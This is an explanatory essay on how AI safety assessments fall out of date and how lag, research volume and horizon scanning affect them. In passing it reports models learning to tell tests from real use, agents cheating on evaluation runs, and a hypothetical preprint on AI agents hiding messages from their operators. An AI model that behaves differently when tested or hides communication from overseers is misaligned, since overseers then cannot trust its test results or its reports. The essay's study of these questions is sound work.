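# Keeping AI Safety Assessments Current with Fast-Moving Research

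## What AI safety assessments are for and why they fall out of date

An AI safety assessment is a structured judgement of the evidence on what AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and which safeguards work. Experts write it for ministers, officials and others who have to make decisions. Most assessments now concern general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as large language models. The experts have to explain how far to trust research findings and what is still unknown, whereas a literature review only summarises the findings for specialists.

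The best-known example, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report is written for policymakers but recommends no particular policy. A separate panel of 40 scientists and experts issued a preliminary report in July 2026. The United Nations (2026) presented it as an evidence base for governments, with a full report to follow in 2027.

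National bodies write assessments too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests leading models, wrote its *Frontier AI Trends Report* for governments, industry and the public. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses, so a company's security manager may act on an assessment without reading it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, does narrower assessments of single models, sometimes before their developers release them.

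### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers handle what they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act early on weak evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The UN panel describes the same problem, noting that clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

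In 2025, several developers had to decide whether to release new AI models without knowing whether they would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, note that the companies could neither prove the risk nor exclude it after testing, and released the models with extra safeguards. Evidence on employment is still coming in. Early studies find no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists disagree about what comes next, so a government that wants a settled answer will have to wait.

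In both cases, part of the delay is spent waiting for evidence that does not exist yet, because a harm takes time to show or a study takes time to run. Writing reports faster does not shorten this wait. The rest is spent waiting for existing evidence to reach the person deciding, which better assessment methods can shorten.

### Where the time goes

The lag is the time between a finding becoming available and its use in a policy decision. It has four parts when counted from the point at which only the experimenters have the result, and a different method addresses each part.

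Safety measurements take time to produce and publish. METR measures the *time horizon* of new models, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that staff set up access to the model, adjust the surrounding software on a small set of tasks, launch six runs of every task in a larger set, and then check the runs for cheating. This typically takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can come much later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and METR posted the model's time horizon on 3 February 2026. Some reports also need the developer's approval. OpenAI's communications and legal staff, for example, had to approve METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* because it drew on confidential information. Trackers like METR's and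 preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, shorten this part of the lag. Where there are no data to publish, expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining and combining experts' judgements, can provide an estimate in the meantime.

After a result is published, someone who writes assessments still has to notice it. Bengio and colleagues observe that nobody maintains a single, comprehensive and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities, so policymakers have to work through many separate benchmarks and sources. Watching for new product names is not enough, because capabilities can change between versions of the same model. AISI tested two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may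 matter later, addresses this part of the lag.

Delay also builds up between an assessment's evidence cut-off, the date after which it takes in no new research, and its release. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025 and released their report in February 2026, after rounds of review by outside experts, government nominees, industry and civil society. Their report is a periodic synthesis, which gathers and judges research at set intervals. A living review, which its authors update continually or whenever important new evidence appears, shortens this delay because a small revision needs less drafting and checking than a new edition.

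Authors have the least control over the time from release to decision, though they can choose the release date. The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But presenting findings to a meeting still falls well short of a decision. A more thorough remedy is the "if-then" commitment, in which a company or government decides in advance what it will do if a model shows a given dangerous capability, so that most of the deliberation happens before the finding arrives.

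### How old the newest evidence is

For a periodic report, simple arithmetic gives the age of the newest evidence. Let *P* be the production time, from evidence cut-off to release, and *T* the interval between one release and the next. On the day of release the newest evidence is *P* old. At a time *t* after release it is *P + t* old, and just before the next edition appears it is *P + T* old. Since *t* runs evenly from 0 to *T*, it averages *T*/2, and the average age over the whole cycle is

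*P + T*/2.

If a report takes two months to produce and comes out once a year, its newest evidence is 2 months old at release and 14 months old when the next edition replaces it, or 8 months old on average. The *International AI Safety Report* comes close to this schedule, with about two months from cut-off to release and thirteen months between the first two editions. Publishing every six months with the same production time would reduce the range to 2 to 8 months and the average to 5.

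Cutting a month from the time it takes to produce a report makes its evidence a month fresher throughout the cycle, while cutting a month from the interval between reports makes it only half a month fresher on average. But the interval can be cut by much more. Even if a yearly report took only a day to write and review, its newest evidence would be six months old on average over the following year. Interim updates reduce this delay, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued for them when they published one in 2025, saying that the field moves too fast for a single annual report.

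The same formula gives the delay for a new finding. A result that appears at a random time waits, on average, *T*/2 for the next cut-off and then *P* for the release. METR published its measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, on 19 December 2025, about three weeks after the cut-off for the February report. Without an interim update, such a result stays out of the report for a year.

All these figures are lower limits because they leave out the time before publication and the time a government takes to act. They also describe only the newest evidence in a report, and much of the rest is older. For example, Bengio and colleagues relied on a 2024 study for the rate at which algorithms become more efficient.

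### What the age means for a fast-moving measure

Whether eight months matters depends on how much has changed in that time. One measure is the 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% time horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. Bengio and colleagues had used the older figure of about seven months.

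A quantity that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power *a/D* while the evidence ages *a* months. The table gives this factor for both doubling times.

| Point in the cycle (production time: 2 months) | Age of newest evidence | Growth at a 4-month doubling | Growth at a 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of release | 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Average, six-month cycle | 5 months | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
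| Average, yearly cycle | 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| End of a yearly cycle | 14 months | 11 times | 4 times |

At the faster rate, halfway between editions of a yearly report, the published time horizon is a quarter as long as the current one. Just before the next edition, it is about an eleventh as long. Averaged over the year, the current horizon is about 4.8 times the published one, rather than 4 times, because the gap widens faster late in the cycle.

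If a report gives the trend as well as the score, readers can update the score themselves, provided the trend holds. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* published a similar figure. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on were well above even that faster trend.

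The doubling is only an illustration, not a general rate of decay, and it does not mean that a safety assessment loses three quarters of its value in eight months. A time horizon describes success on self-contained, automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, so twice the task length does not mean twice the harm. AISI says that its measurements do not show how these capabilities would perform against defended, real-world systems, and it warns against treating its fitted curve as a forecast.

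Safety findings also age in different ways. Some hardly age at all. For example, nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, once its developer has released it, and that will still be true in two years. Others hold only until a capability passes some level, as with METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR put the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged that even 20 hours would fall short of what the catastrophic scenarios under study required. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would take nearly a year to reach 20 hours. A conclusion with that much margin can hold through several doublings, although METR limited its own to the next six months and could not rule out a break in the trend.

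For many findings there is no rate to apply. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks. Newer tools may or may not have reversed that result, and the only way to find out is to repeat the study. They also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results especially less reliable, whether or not the capability being tested has changed.

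### Half an hour and three hours

In the February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues listed progress in AI coding agents among the key developments. They wrote that agents could now reliably finish some jobs that take a programmer roughly half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" meant about 80% of the time, and elsewhere the report gives 25 and 30 minutes for that success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best measured time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three months after the report's release, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker at 3 hours 6 minutes, about six times the report's figure.

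The two numbers come from different sets of tasks. At the cut-off, METR was still using its original suite of 170 tasks, on which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of around 30 minutes, with a confidence interval from 9 to 80 minutes. METR announced the present suite on 29 January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it has 228 tasks, and the number that would take a person eight hours or more has risen from 14 to 31. Recent models tend to score higher on the new suite. In a table in Wikipedia's *METR* article, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max goes from 32 minutes to 41, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 27 to 42. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model released by the end of November 2025, has a horizon of 43 minutes on the new suite.

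The new figure of 3 hours 6 minutes is a little over four times those 43 minutes, so the change of suite accounts for roughly a third of the apparent sixfold jump. This comparison is approximate because some of the table's rows may predate a correction that METR made in March. Doubling every four months would have produced a factor of about 2.5 between the start of December and 8 May. The actual rise was steeper, though a single strong model accounts for about half of it and the error bars are wide.

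Bengio and colleagues correctly reported half an hour, the figure METR had published by their cut-off. METR posted the Gemini 3 Pro figure only in February. Careful readers could not have corrected for the delay either, because extrapolating from half an hour at the report's own seven-month doubling time gives about 50 minutes by early May. Surveying experts is much quicker, but it had the same problem. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. While the survey was still open, METR published a new figure that was within 20 minutes of 3.4 hours.

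## How the volume and instability of research limit an assessment

Publishing reports more often helps only if the panel can review the new research in the time it has. More research comes out than any panel can read, and some findings change after the panel has read them.

### How many papers there are

Many AI researchers first post their work on arXiv, a free server for preprints. According to *Article statistics for 2025*, arXiv received 136,823 new computer science papers that year, or about 375 a day. It received 70,084 in 2022 (*Article statistics for 2022*), so the number grew by about 25% a year and nearly doubled in three years. The computer science papers from 2025 alone equal nearly a twentieth of the 2.98 million papers arXiv has received in all subjects since 1991 (*Monthly Submissions*, 2026). Growth continued into 2026. *Authors and titles for January 2026* had 10,471 entries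 before the month ended, compared with 9,602 for all of January 2025, even counting papers cross-listed from other subjects.

Computer science includes much besides AI. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) counts AI papers separately for its yearly AI Index, using a program that sorts English-language papers by topic from details such as title and abstract. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports about 258,000 AI publications for 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013 but only 6.3% more than in 2023. The arXiv figures may grow faster partly because researchers who once published only in journals now also post preprints, which adds to arXiv's intake without adding research. The 25% figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast knowledge about AI is growing, though it describes the intake that a panel has to search.

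Other counting methods give different totals. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks English-language research in its own collection of articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine for 2019 to 2024, roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in six years. Stanford HAI's count would reach only 1.55 million even if each year had matched 2024's total. Research on large language models grew especially fast. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on them over the same six years, with growth of 886%.

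### What counts as AI safety research

A safety panel needs only a fraction of these papers, but researchers do not agree on which. ETO observes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading repositories, so ETO wrote its own, deliberately broad definition. The definition covers research on making AI systems work as intended in real use, with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness to hostile inputs, explainability, bias, alignment with human intentions and monitoring. Staff labelled sample articles by hand and used them to test simple rules, such as keywords. ETO used the rules that were right at least 74% of the time to label a larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on that set.

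ETO counts 11,829 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) uses a much narrower method, a keyword search of papers accepted by six leading AI conferences.

| Count | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | All new computer science papers | 136,823 in 2025 |
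| Stanford HAI, all AI | English-language AI publications | About 258,000 in 2024 |
| ETO, AI safety | English-language articles under a broad definition | About 56,000 in 2019–2024, or 9,300 a year |
| Stanford HAI, responsible AI | Six conferences: privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | 1,521 in 2025 |
| Stanford HAI, security and safety | The same six conferences | 641 in 2025 |

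ETO's yearly average is more than 14 times Stanford HAI's conference count for security and safety. Much of the gap arises because the two organisations searched different sources, and the rest because they counted different topics. For example, Stanford HAI includes privacy, while ETO leaves out most research on privacy-preserving methods.

Even the broad definition leaves out subjects that an assessment has to cover. ETO excludes research on indirect effects of AI, such as large-scale deployment destabilising a government, and seldom counts research on public policy or papers whose main evidence is a better benchmark score. Bengio and colleagues cover labour markets and trends in capabilities in their report, and a search limited to ETO's AI safety articles would miss much of the evidence on both.

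Publication counts can change between editions of the same research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, of which 30%, or about 13,500, had American authors. The next edition replaced 2018 with 2024, a year of much higher output, yet its American total was only 11,829. ETO reports that American research grew 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the lower total more likely comes from ETO's changes to its records, which included more accurate data on authors' affiliations. A panel that compared the two editions could mistake this revision for a decline in American research.

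### The reading load

Let *N* be the number of papers that a search returns, *a* the hours needed to screen each one, *r* the share that prove relevant and *b* the hours needed to read each relevant paper. The reading load in hours is

*H = N·a + N·r·b*.

Suppose a search returns 10,000 papers, screening takes 3 minutes per paper, and 2% are relevant and take 2 hours each to read. Screening takes 500 hours and reading takes 400, for a total of 900 hours. One person working full time would need about 23 weeks, not counting discussion or writing. In careful reviews, two people screen every paper independently, which raises the total to 1,400 hours. If the number of papers grows by 25% a year and nothing else changes, the 900-hour total for a single screener rises to about 1,760 hours after three years.

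Screening takes longer than reading when fewer than 2.5% of the papers are relevant (*r* < *a/b*), so faster screening, including automated screening, helps most with broad searches. It would save little time on the 641 security and safety papers in Stanford HAI's count. If all of them were relevant, they would take 32 hours to screen and 1,282 hours to read, which is more than the total for the 10,000 mixed papers.

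A narrower search reduces the load but misses relevant papers. For example, stricter keywords might return 4,000 papers, including 160 of the 200 relevant ones. Precision, the share of papers found that are relevant, would double from 2% to 4%, and the load would fall from 900 hours to 520. Recall, the share of relevant papers found, would drop to 80%, and the panel would not know which 40 relevant papers it had missed.

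### Machine-written papers

Some of the growth comes from papers that language models wrote and nobody checked properly, though it is unclear how much. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would accept computer science review articles and position papers only if they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes arXiv's complaint that it had been flooded with low-effort papers, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".

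In May 2026 arXiv set a one-year ban for authors who clearly had not checked a model's output. According to 404 Media, arXiv accepts proof such as invented references or a leftover note from the model to fill in real numbers. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describes the standard as "incontrovertible evidence" in CERN Courier (2026). The rule will therefore catch careless authors, but a fabricated study with genuine references can still get through. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale.

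Monthly totals do not show whether the rule on reviews has reduced the volume. Computer science submissions fell by 17% from October to November 2025, just after the announcement. But they also fell by 11% between the same months of 2022, and the drop from October to December was steeper in 2022 than in 2025. The rule also makes it harder for assessment panels to catch up on unfamiliar topics. A good review article is often the quickest way to do so, but such articles now reach arXiv only after peer review, which can take months.

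Suppose machine-written papers add 2,000 items to the invented search, 2% of them look relevant, and screeners now need 4 minutes per paper because they must check for signs of fabrication. Screening rises to 800 hours and reading to 480. The panel works 1,280 hours instead of 900 but learns nothing more. If it fails to spot the fakes, they also distort its conclusions. Reynolds warns in *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* that fake papers threaten the whole practice of combining studies into reviews, and argues that reviews must respond when authors update papers or journals retract them.

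### What a sample leaves out

A panel with *C* hours can handle *C/(a + r·b)* papers. In the original example, each paper takes an average of 0.09 hours. Five experts who each give ten hours a week for eight weeks have 400 hours together, enough for about 4,400 of the 10,000 papers, so they have to sample.

A random sample would represent the literature fairly, but a panel that handles 44% of the papers this way has a 56% chance of missing any particular one, and a safety finding can depend on a single study. Choosing papers by citations, well-known conferences or familiar names instead introduces bias. American organisations contribute to 21% of the AI safety articles in ETO's data but to 30% of the highly cited ones. India's share falls from 4% of all the articles to 2% of the highly cited ones, although its output grew faster than that of any other country in ETO's top ten. Citations also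 take time to accumulate, so relying on them favours older papers, which a panel trying to stay current needs least.

Climate science had the same problem earlier. In *Learning about climate change solutions in the IPCC and beyond* (2017), Minx and colleagues warned that research was growing too fast for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses it, and called for more systematic reviews. In *A topography of climate change research* (2020), Callaghan and colleagues mapped more than 400,000 climate publications using topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they share. They compared this map with the work that IPCC reports cite and found that recent reports over-represented the social sciences, contrary to a common belief, and under-represented technical work on solutions, especially in agriculture and engineering.

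AI panels could use the same kind of map to see which topics they neglect, but it would show less of their evidence. Callaghan and colleagues drew on the Web of Science, which mostly indexes peer-reviewed journals. A map of AI safety research built the same way would miss METR's tracker, AISI's blog posts and most of what developers publish about their own models. The IPCC also has several years for each assessment cycle, while an AI panel that publishes yearly would have to draw the map, read it and fill the gaps within months.

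The number of papers may exaggerate the problem. Many papers make a small change to a known method or repeat a familiar test on another model, so a small core of studies may contain most of what a panel needs. Citations give this argument some support. By ETO's averages, highly cited articles make up about 14% of AI safety articles with American authors and receive about 68% of the citations, and the figures for China are almost the same. But citations measure attention, and a new study that contradicts the core has not yet been cited.

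Whether a core set of studies is enough also depends on the question. One sound demonstration can establish that an attack defeats a safeguard, and fifty more like it would add little. A claim about how much AI tools speed up programmers needs several studies, because the answer may vary with the programmers, the tasks and the tools. Repeating a test on a newer model is not redundant either.

A panel can quickly check whether it has missed many important papers. Suppose it reads a core of 1,000 papers and screens a random 300 of the other 9,000, which takes 15 hours. If none of the 300 would change a conclusion, the panel can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest would. Since 1% of 9,000 is 90 papers, the check can rule out widespread omissions but can't show that the panel has found every decisive study.

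### Findings that change after publication

Even a panel that has read the right papers cannot treat them as settled. Authors revise preprints, testers correct their measurements, developers replace the models under study, and companies never share some of their evidence.

Nearly a quarter of the AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024 were in preprint servers and other repositories. Some will still appear in a journal or at a conference, so the share that never passes peer review is smaller. In the meantime, their authors can post new versions at the same web address. Fowlie (2026) reports that revisions rose sharply in every arXiv category in early 2026, but doubted that authors were using AI tools to produce them. A panel can record which version it read and check for a newer one shortly before releasing its assessment.

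Corrections to measurements are harder to handle because they affect every paper that used the measurement. METR's March 2026 correction, which it discusses in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If time horizons double every four months, a 20% cut amounts to five or six weeks of progress, less than the usual delay between an evidence cut-off and a release. In June METR gave three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider its figures robust. An assessment that quoted only one of the three would not show this uncertainty.

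Faults in a benchmark can do more damage. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automated tests to check the solutions. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers an audit of the benchmark that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

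Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting good solutions, while earlier exposure raises them by letting models answer from memory, so a panel cannot correct old scores by adding or subtracting a few points. It also cannot switch to another benchmark without checking that one too. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, in 2026.

A correct result may describe a model that has since been replaced. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025, about one every four days, and 19 of them came from OpenAI. Any yearly report, including the AI Index, faces this problem. Stanford HAI describes a test of whether models can distinguish knowledge from belief, in which they did badly when a false statement was presented as something the user believed. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. But OpenAI had released GPT-4o's successor,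 GPT-5, in 2025. A panel can use the finding to decide what to test in current models, but not to predict how they would score.

Developers keep some evidence private. They released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, which Stanford HAI says limits outsiders' ability to reproduce results and check safety claims. Companies built 87 of the 95 models and universities built one, yet universities produce 68% of AI publications and companies 11%. A panel that relies on published papers therefore learns mainly what people outside the companies could find out.

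Developers are also disclosing less about their models. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The major gaps are in information about training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release. A panel cannot fill these gaps by reading more research. Without access to the evidence, it cannot tell whether a developer's claim was ever true or whether it still holds after the next update.

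### How quickly reviews go out of date

The best-known measurement of how long reviews last comes from medicine. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, all published between 1995 and 2005 and based on randomised or nearly randomised trials. For each review, they looked for the first new evidence that called for an update. Evidence counted if it changed whether a main result was statistically significant, changed the size of an effect by at least 50%, or was important in another way, such as showing a harm.

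A study of 100 reviews used survival analysis, a method that estimates how long things last even when some outlast the study. The median review lasted 5.5 years before it needed an update, but 23% needed one within two years and 15% within one. For 7%, the new evidence had already appeared by the time the review was published. Forty-three of the reviews showed no sign of needing an update by the end of the study.

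The 5.5-year figure does not carry over to AI because the capability of the best models keeps changing. A drug stays the same while trials accumulate, so new evidence mostly refines the estimate of its effect. If time horizons double every four months, they rise by 50% in about ten weeks, enough to meet the medical criterion for an update. A report that takes two months to produce would then be close to the threshold when it is released. At the older seven-month doubling time, the same rise would take about four months.

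The wide spread in the medical results is more useful, because AI findings also age at different rates. A panel could give each finding its own review date or condition instead of one expiry date for the whole report. A benchmark score might lapse after three months or when the benchmark's makers correct the test, while the finding that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released could stand until someone shows otherwise.

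## Horizon scanning: finding important developments early

Giving each finding its own review condition works only if someone notices when the condition is met, which is one job of horizon scanning. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, call this issue-centred scanning, in which scanners follow issues already on a list and look for evidence that each one is growing or fading. In exploratory scanning, they look for issues that nobody has listed yet, for example by spotting an early paper on a technology that could have large effects. An AI panel needs issue-centred scanning to learn that models have passed a capability level named in its last report, and exploratory scanning to find a new kind of attack.

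### The stages of a scan

Authors divide the work in different ways. The table uses six stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What people do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | The users' needs and the budget | Choose the field, the time span and the participants | A guiding question and instructions for scanners |
| Search | The guiding question | Look through papers, news, patents and social media, and ask contacts | A large, untidy set of possible signals |
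| Filter | The possible signals | Remove irrelevant items and repeats, and group related ones | A long list of separate issues |
| Score | The long list and criteria such as novelty and impact | Rate every issue | A shortlist |
| Check | The shortlist | Look for evidence for and against each issue, discuss it and score it again | A final list |
| Report | The final list | Write short summaries | A document for decision-makers and a list of issues to keep watching |

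A short trial scan can show whether the scope is workable. Wintle and colleagues describe a US Forest Service team that began with "natural resources and the environment" and narrowed the topic to forests after a trial scan showed it was too broad. The final list usually contains 10 to 30% of the issues proposed. Its length also depends on the reader, since a busy policymaker may have time for only 15 to 20 half-page summaries.

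Literature reviewers start from a defined question and judge how well all the relevant studies answer it. Horizon scanners are looking for which questions to ask, so they accept much weaker material, including a single unverified social media post. Forecasters estimate how likely a defined event is by a given date. Suppose a preprint describes a new way for AI agents to hide messages from their operators. A scanner would put it on the list, a reviewer would ask how strong the evidence is across all such studies, and a forecaster might estimate the chance that a developer reports the behaviour in a released model before 2028.

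Horizon scanning is hard to reconcile with evidence-based policy because the most useful issues often have the least evidence behind them. Cuhls (2019) observes in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* that scanners often gather signals without working out what they mean or what to do about them. A list of signals can help an assessment panel decide where to look, but the panel still has to judge the evidence.

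### How the conservation scans choose their issues

William Sutherland, of Cambridge's zoology department, has led a yearly scan of issues that could affect wildlife conservation since 2009. The scan uses a modified Delphi method, in which experts score issues in more than one round. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the 17th scan, which had 26 participants, including scientists and policymakers.

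Each participant submitted two to five little-known issues that might affect conservation in the next 5 to 10 years. To find them, participants drew on their own research and consulted an estimated 700 other people. They submitted 96 issues in all. The organisers ruled out six about current shifts in funding and merged two pairs of similar issues, which left 88.

Everyone then privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 on novelty and potential impact. People tire when they score a long list, so the organisers handed out three versions in different orders. They converted each person's scores into ranks from 1 to 88 and used these to draw up a shortlist. Three issues counted as too well known because more than 55% of participants had heard of them. Participants could argue for keeping a well-known issue or adding one ranked below 37th. The group agreed to one such request, and 35 issues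 went forward.

Each participant investigated four or five of these issues, none of them their own, so three or four people checked each one. According to Wintle and colleagues, the organisers usually assign an issue to people who are not experts in it, hoping they will have fewer preconceptions, and the experts add their knowledge in the discussion. The group met in September 2025, debated each issue and scored it again straight afterwards. The organisers converted these scores to ranks too, and published the 15 issues with the best median (middle) rank.

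An invented example shows why they use ranks. Three people each score three issues, and the number in brackets is the issue's rank by that person's scores.

| | Issue A | Issue B | Issue C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 950 (1st) | 300 (2nd) | 100 (3rd) |
| Scorer 2 | 510 (2nd) | 540 (1st) | 500 (3rd) |
| Scorer 3 | 610 (2nd) | 640 (1st) | 600 (3rd) |
| Mean score | 690 | 493 | 400 |
| Median score | 610 | 540 | 500 |
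| Median rank | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |

Two of the three scorers prefer issue B, yet issue A has the highest mean score, because scorer 1 uses the whole scale while the others stay near the middle. Taking the median does not help, since scorer 3 gives everything about 100 points more than scorer 2. Converting each person's scores to ranks removes both differences and puts B first.

Ranks also lose information. If scorer 1 gave issue A 950 points because they knew something the others did not, the ranks don't show how far ahead of the other issues they placed it. Scorer 1 can try to persuade the others in the discussion before the second round.

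The 2026 scan appeared online on 2 December 2025, up to three months after the workshop. By the formula in the first section, the issues in a yearly scan that takes three months to produce are nine months old on average, counting only from the workshop. This delay matters little to conservationists looking 5 to 10 years ahead. But a capability that doubles every four months grows nearly fivefold in nine months, so an AI panel that copied the procedure would need to run it more often or monitor developments between rounds.

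### How often the warnings came true

In *Ten Years On*, the organisers reviewed the 15 issues from their first scan, in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. The reviewers wrote a short account of each issue, counted how often scientific papers and news articles mentioned it before and after the scan, and scored how much its importance had changed.

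Eleven of the 15 issues therefore came to matter at least moderately, and some had been obscure at the time. Wintle and colleagues report a 2010 survey of 12 global conservation organisations, in which 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. However, the organisers were judging their own scan, and counts of mentions measure attention rather than harm. The assessment also had no comparison group. If three quarters of the issues the panel rejected in 2009 had become just as important, 11 out of 15 would not be evidence of skill in choosing.

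Deciding what counts as a hit can be difficult. Sutherland and colleagues looked back at six issues from the 2016 scan, including artificial superintelligence. They say that artificial superintelligence has developed rapidly, but the developments they describe are mostly conservation tools, such as software that identifies species and processes sound recordings. A strict judge might say that these tools are not what the 2016 panel named, so the issue should not count as a hit.

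The 2016 scan also warned of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the sea ice retreated. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years. The predicted fishing did not happen, but the warning may still have been right, since nobody can tell whether the scan influenced the agreement. For this reason, Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that scans are meant to improve preparedness rather than accuracy.

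Health agencies have tested their scans more formally. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) treated the predictions of the UK's main early warning centre for health technologies like the results of a diagnostic test. It compared each prediction with experts' opinion of the technology's impact three to five years later. The centre had correctly predicted the impact of 71% of the technologies that experts later judged important (the sensitivity of its predictions).

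Spain's health technology scanners identified 338 emerging technologies between 2016 and 2023. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) found in a preliminary analysis that 31% of those from the main sources later had a full assessment, and that the scanners had identified every one of them three years earlier. Three years is a useful head start. The scanners found some of the other 69% too recently for an assessment to have followed, so not all of these were false alarms.

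### Why misses are harder to count

Reviewers can count a scan's hits from its old list, but to count its misses they need a list of everything that became important, compiled independently of the scan. Suppose 40 developments became important in conservation over the ten years after 2009. The panel's 11 hits would be 73% of its own list but only 28% of the important developments. Nobody knows the real figure, and Wintle and colleagues say that research on missed issues is still needed. Simpson and colleagues' 71% also covers only technologies for which the centre had made a prediction, so it leaves out any that the centre never noticed.

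Sutherland and colleagues deliberately left out recent cuts to conservation funding, despite their obvious importance, because they were already happening and widely known. An AI panel that followed this rule would drop many of the risks that ministers ask about most, so it would need a separate watch list for known issues.

A panel could measure its misses with modest effort. It could keep a record of the issues it rejected and rescore them after two years, which would also provide the comparison group the 2009 review lacked. It could also check how many of the key developments listed in a later assessment had appeared in an earlier scan. For each one missing, the panel could look at whether nobody had submitted it or the panel had rejected it, which would suggest whether the problem was in the search or the scoring.

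### Scans and incident databases for AI

Some public bodies already scan for developments in AI, though not always for risks. The Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University, part of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), scans for new health technologies, including AI products, so that health services and research funders can prepare for them. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes how its staff match their sources to a technology's maturity. For early ideas they search patents, news, funding calls and registries of early clinical trials, while for products close to approval they can use journal articles and regulatory documents. In one scan of AI technologies, an analyst reviewed 1,727 trial registry entries and kept 143.

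Other horizon scanning covers AI as part of a wider field. Analysts in the Singapore government's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme collect material and use software to classify the opinions in it as positive, negative or neutral. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge has produced a series of scans since 2017 using methods like Sutherland's.

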